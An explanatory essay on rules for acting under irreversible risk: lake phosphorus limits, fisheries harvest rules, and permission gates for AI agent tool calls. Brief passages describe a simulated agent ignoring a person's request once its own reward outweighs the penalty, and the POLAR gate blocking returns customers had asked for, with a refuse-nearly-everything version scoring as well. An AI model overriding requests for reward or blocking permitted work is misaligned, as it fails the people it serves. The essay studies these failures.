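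Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tested whether their result depended on the exact parameters. They randomly changed the parameters of the most complex fishery, typically by 4 to 20 per cent, and retrained the agent for each new set of values. The agent kept its advantage over constant escapement. The test shows that the method works for many different fisheries, but it does not show how an agent trained on one would manage another.

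They suggest training a single agent on many models but leave that for future work. An agent trained with values of β from 0.24 to 0.27 would probably fish more cautiously than one trained only with 0.25. Using several value networks, as Eysenbach and colleagues did, would not replace this training, because networks trained on the same wrong simulator can all give the same wrong answer. A wide range of parameters would not help either if every simulator left out the same mechanism. An agent trained on a thousand simulated lakes with no phosphorus in the mud would still predict that Shagawa Lake would clear soon after the new treatment plant opened.

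## Turn the estimate into a rule for acting

After a council has estimated how likely its lake is to collapse and how long recovery would take, it still has to decide how much phosphorus to allow. It can set a hard limit on the risk, subtract a penalty for the risk from the benefits, or choose the option with the highest expected value, including the value of what it might learn by waiting.

### Hard limits and penalties

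Let C be the farm income a plan gives up and R its chance of collapse. In an appendix, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, compare three ways to choose a plan:

- Limit: minimise C, subject to R ≤ δ
- Penalty: minimise C + λR
- Strict priority: minimise R first, and use C only to break ties

Krakovna and colleagues object that hard limits are too inflexible for an agent with a general task. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable could not make an omelette, however large the reward, because it cannot unbreak the eggs. The Future of Life Institute adds that after one irreversible step, a rule that protects only the starting state no longer discourages further irreversible steps. The unreachability score has the same flaw. Krakovna and colleagues accept that limits work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid,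 as a lake council usually does.

A penalty lets an agent take an irreversible action when the benefit is large enough, but this means a large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studied a simulated agent that gets a reward of 3 for bringing someone water and r for carrying on with its own task. If the penalty for ignoring the request is c, the agent ignores it whenever r is above 3 + c. A penalty of 10 fails once r passes 13, and raising the penalty to 1,000 only moves that threshold to 1,003. Balogh proves that a fixed penalty is enough only if rewards have a known bound. If every action is worth between −M and M, c has to exceed 2M. A veto removes the forbidden actions before the agent compares rewards, so no reward can outweigh it.

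A veto still depends on the judgement behind it. One of Balogh's agents had a working veto that considered only immediate harm. When the water was poisoned, it postponed a request, which did no harm at the time but left it with only harmful choices one step later. A council using the same kind of veto would make the same mistake with a lake that is still clear but already beyond saving.

*LexiSafe* (2026) compares penalties with strict priority in a driving simulator. When the penalty put a small weight on crashes, the trained driver often exceeded the crash limit to earn more reward. With strict priority, it stayed within the limit and still earned a high reward.

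Strict priority suits a lake less well. Any extra load makes a collapse slightly more likely, so a council that put R first would cut the load as far as it could, even to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. Shakerinava and colleagues say that strict priority is appropriate only for goals that people cannot trade off. A limit with δ at, say, 5 per cent lets the farms add some load.

An expected-value calculation includes how much the farms gain, how much harm a collapse would do and what a survey could reveal. But with this rule too, a large enough gain can outweigh the value placed on clear water.

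### The limit that fisheries use

Fisheries managers have long combined a hard limit with a gradual reduction above it. Brown, Fulton and colleagues (2012), in *How long can fisheries management delay action*, give a typical rule for setting the catch H from the estimated stock B:

H = 0, if B is below B_lim

H = H_max × (B − B_lim)/(B_upp − B_lim), if B is between B_lim and B_upp

H = H_max, if B is above B_upp

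B_lim, the limit reference point, is set at 20 per cent of the unfished stock, and B_upp is 50 per cent. H_max is the largest catch the stock can sustain, which is 12.5 per cent of the unfished stock if the stock grows by up to 50 per cent a year. The catch falls to 8.3 per cent when the stock is at 40 per cent of its unfished size, to 4.2 per cent at 30 per cent, and to zero below 20 per cent.

This rule depends on how many fish are left, regardless of how much the stock changed this year. Managers therefore cannot get around it by reducing the stock in small steps if they measure the stock correctly and act on the result.

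Fishery managers often act late. Brown and colleagues found delays of 5 to 7 years for orange roughy off south-east Australia, at least 8 years for North Sea cod, and 15 to 25 years for fish in Lake IJsselmeer in the Netherlands. Delays also tend to favour fishing. Managers of Canada's Atlantic groundfish, the group that includes cod, used to make only half of any cut that scientists recommended, but the full amount of any increase.

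The team simulated 5,000 fisheries for each length of delay. When the stock's growth rate halved over 50 years, delays of more than five years made a collapse more likely, and a 15-year delay reduced the total catch by about 40 per cent. Changing B_lim made little difference unless it was set at zero. Lowering H_max worked best, because it protects the stock even before managers notice a decline. Keeping the chance of collapse at 5 per cent despite long delays meant giving up about 15 per cent of the catch.

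When productivity falls, managers must also decide whether to recalculate the reference points. Suppose the rule sets the share of the stock that boats may catch each year, up to 25 per cent, and the sea can suddenly support only half as many fish. If managers keep the old points, the stock settles at 36 per cent of its original unfished size, and the yearly catch is 5.0 per cent of that original size. If they halve both points, the rule allows heavier fishing of an already weakened stock, which settles at 25 per cent with a yearly catch of 6.25 per cent.

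Szuwalski, Hollowed and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended consequences of climate-adaptive fisheries management targets*, found the same effect in projections for Bering Sea snow crab. Recalculating the targets raised the average catch by 19 per cent in the 2030s, but from 2050, keeping the old targets gave 10 per cent higher catches and left 28 per cent more crab in the sea. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* reports the opposite for three other stocks, where rules that followed productivity left more fish in the water during bad periods. These rules worked best when the change lasted for decades and managers detected it quickly, so a manager with slow assessments has more reason to keep the old targets.

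Harvest rules cannot make up for a failure of reproduction. Zahner, Goethel and colleagues, in *Comparing alternative harvest strategies to address robustness to recruitment variability and uncertainty*, tested ten strategies for Alaskan sablefish, and none prevented a decline during a simulated 20-year failure of reproduction. Caps on the catch kept the population larger, but limits on how fast the catch could change added to the risk.

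### How software agents ask permission

Developers of software agents face a similar choice each time an agent calls a tool, such as one that edits a file or issues a refund. *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026) sorts 536 such tools from 20 servers into five Reversibility Classes.

| Class | What the agent can recover | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing to recover, because the call changes nothing | Act | 333 |
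| R1 | The exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | An acceptable equivalent, at a known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3 | The earlier state, but only with human help or open-ended effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | Nothing, because the effect is permanent | Never act alone | 115 |

People can easily disagree about these labels. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions and chose the same class for 75 (50.7 per cent), a higher class for 67 and a lower one for six. The tools' built-in safety hints implied a different class for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. Nobody knows which labels are correct, so these figures measure only disagreement.

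The study's recovery tests are more informative and show that whether an agent can undo an action depends on what it saved beforehand and what happened afterwards. In all eight tests where someone else had later edited the file, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in different paragraphs. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

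Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a graded score instead of classes. Before an agent acts, their program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action. A step that reverses the effect exactly scores w, the confidence that a human expert assigned to it. A step that only compensates for the effect scores w(1 − loss), and an irreversible effect scores zero. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. If that step is a compensating one with w = 0.95, the program allows the action at a loss of 10 per cent (a score of 0.855) but blocks it at 20 per cent (0.76).

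The program improved average task scores in eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. It helped most with weaker models handling airline bookings, and often lowered scores in retail, where it blocked returns that customers had probably asked for. In one airline test, the full version improved the score by 0.080. A version that could find almost no way to undo anything, and so refused nearly every change, improved it by 0.087. Kang and colleagues therefore cannot show that searching for an undo sequence helps more than simply refusing changes.

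Taking the minimum also ignores the number of steps. Ten steps that each score 0.9 get a combined score of 0.9, but if each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, all ten would work only 35 per cent of the time.

### Why a lake is harder to restore than a file

Nobody can save a copy of a lake to restore later. A manager may have years of phosphorus readings that describe the lake's earlier state, but the readings don't provide a way to return the lake to it.

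The obvious inverse action may not work either. In a lake with hysteresis, cutting the nutrient load back to its old level may not clear the water. Yet an expert might reasonably list "cut the load" as the exact inverse of "raise the load", which would give a high score.

Software also usually changes as soon as the agent acts, so an immediate check can find the damage, but a lake may take years to respond. By then farmers will have invested in farming that depends on the higher load, and undoing the change will need their cooperation. The Reversibility Classes put all changes to physical states in R3 at least, which is suitably cautious but barely distinguishes a lake that clears in ten years from one that takes seventy.

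*Revisable by Design* argues that once a software agent has acted, only better tools, not better planning, can make the action easier to undo. This also applies to lakes, where it means building the treatment plant or arranging the dredging before raising the load.

### A proposal to raise the load

Suppose farmers ask a council to let them raise the load on a clear lake from 0.30 to 0.45. The council has the inputs below, which are invented, though the recovery figures follow the estimates from lake records.

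| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Target and deadline | Phosphorus below 0.6 within 20 years of any collapse |
| Load at which the lake tips | Best estimate 0.51, standard deviation 0.05 (normal distribution) |
| Recovery after a collapse | 80 per cent chance of 15 years at a load of 0.10, otherwise never |
| Value of clear water | 100 a year |
| Value of each extra 0.01 of load | 1 a year |
| Legal maximum load | 1.00 |
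| Discount rate | 5 per cent |
| Survey | Takes two years and shows whether the tipping load is above 0.45 |

At a load of 0.45, the chance of collapse is 11.5 per cent. If the lake stays clear, the higher load is worth 300 in today's money. If it collapses, the loss is about 1,440: 1,230 for the water and 210 for the farms, which have to cut their load during the clean-up. The proposal therefore has an expected value of 0.885 × 300 − 0.115 × 1,440, or about 100. A smaller rise, to 0.41, is worth about 180.

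Waiting for the survey is better still. If the council raises the load to 0.45 only after a good result, the plan is worth 0.885 × 300/1.05², or about 240. That figure already includes the quasi-option value. The council should pay at most about 60 for the survey.

The penalty in the next table is 5,000 times the expected loss of reachability, discounted by a factor of 0.99 a year. A certain collapse then has a penalty of 1,560, close to the council's own estimate. The last column shows where each rule would stop the increases if farmers kept asking for 0.01 more and the council judged each request separately.

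| Rule | Decision now | If extra load became worth twice as much | Small increases stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit: at most a 5 per cent chance of collapse | Raise to 0.43 | Raise to 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Penalty | Raise to 0.41 | Raise to 1.00 and lose the lake | 0.41 |
| Expected value, no survey | Raise to 0.41 | Raise to 1.00 and lose the lake | 0.41 |
| Expected value, with survey | Wait two years | Raise to 1.00 and lose the lake | Wait |

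In the third column, the gain outweighs the penalty. With a penalty weight of 2,000 instead of 5,000, the agent would give up the lake even at today's values. An expected-value rule can also give up the lake when the gain is large enough, though that may not be a mistake. A council that really values clear water at 100 a year should accept the trade, but one that only guessed that figure could destroy a lake worth more to it than the gain.

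The limit also has a weakness, which can be seen in the last column. No single increase up to a load of 0.46 carries more than a 5 per cent risk, but together they carry 16 per cent. If farmers asked for 0.005 at a time, the load could reach 0.485, with a total risk of 31 per cent. The council therefore has to apply the limit to the total load, as a harvest rule applies to the whole stock. Under the other rules, the agent stops at the right load because it counts the risk that each step adds. But that works only if the agent uses the full range of possible tipping loads. If it used only the best estimate of 0.51, every step up to 0.45 would appear to add no risk.

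The best course for this council is to apply the limit to the total load first, then use expected value to choose among the loads that pass. The council would then wait for the survey, and a good result would bring 0.45 within the limit. *Risk-calibrated harvest control rules for applied fisheries under productivity shifts* takes a similar approach to fishing. It sets the fishing rate so that the chance of the stock ending below 20 per cent of its unfished level, combined across two assumptions about productivity, is 5 per cent.

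The limit still depends on the estimate. If the standard deviation were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the highest permitted load would drop from 0.43 to about 0.35. The limit also has to fall as phosphorus builds up in the mud and lowers the tipping load. Relaxing the definition of a healthy lake would instead loosen the limit, as happened with northern cod.

### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer who knows little about lakes can still judge whether an estimate is fit to act on.

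1. **Does it name a target and a deadline?** "The lake will recover" is too vague to test. "Phosphorus below 0.6 within 20 years, with the load no lower than 0.10" can turn out to be wrong. The reviewer should also record the target, so that nobody can lower it later and call the result a recovery.

2. **Does it list the slow variables?** For each one, such as phosphorus in the mud, the estimate should give the latest measurement and the direction of change. If nobody has measured it, the range of return times should be wider.

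3. **Which cases does it compare?** They should include systems that did not recover, and the estimate should explain how someone chose them. A list of successful clean-ups gives no idea of how often clean-ups fail.

4. **Does it give a range of return times, including "never"?** Canada's two-year forecast for northern cod had no such range. The reviewer should repeat the decision with the worst plausible figures. In the example, doubling the chance that the lake never clears raises the cost of a collapse to about 1,630, and the council should still wait for the survey.

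5. **Can someone observe the stopping condition in time to act on it?** At a load of 0.45 the council would expect phosphorus of about 0.58, so it might promise to cut the load back to 0.30 if the yearly average passes 0.65. Suppose unrecorded runoff pushes the load to 0.55. In the model lake with b = 0.8, phosphorus passes 0.65 after about two years and reaches 1.00 about five years later, when a return to 0.30 no longer clears the water. The promise is useful only if the council can complete the cut within those five years. The managers of the Lake IJsselmeer fishery had already taken at least 15 years to act on scientific advice.
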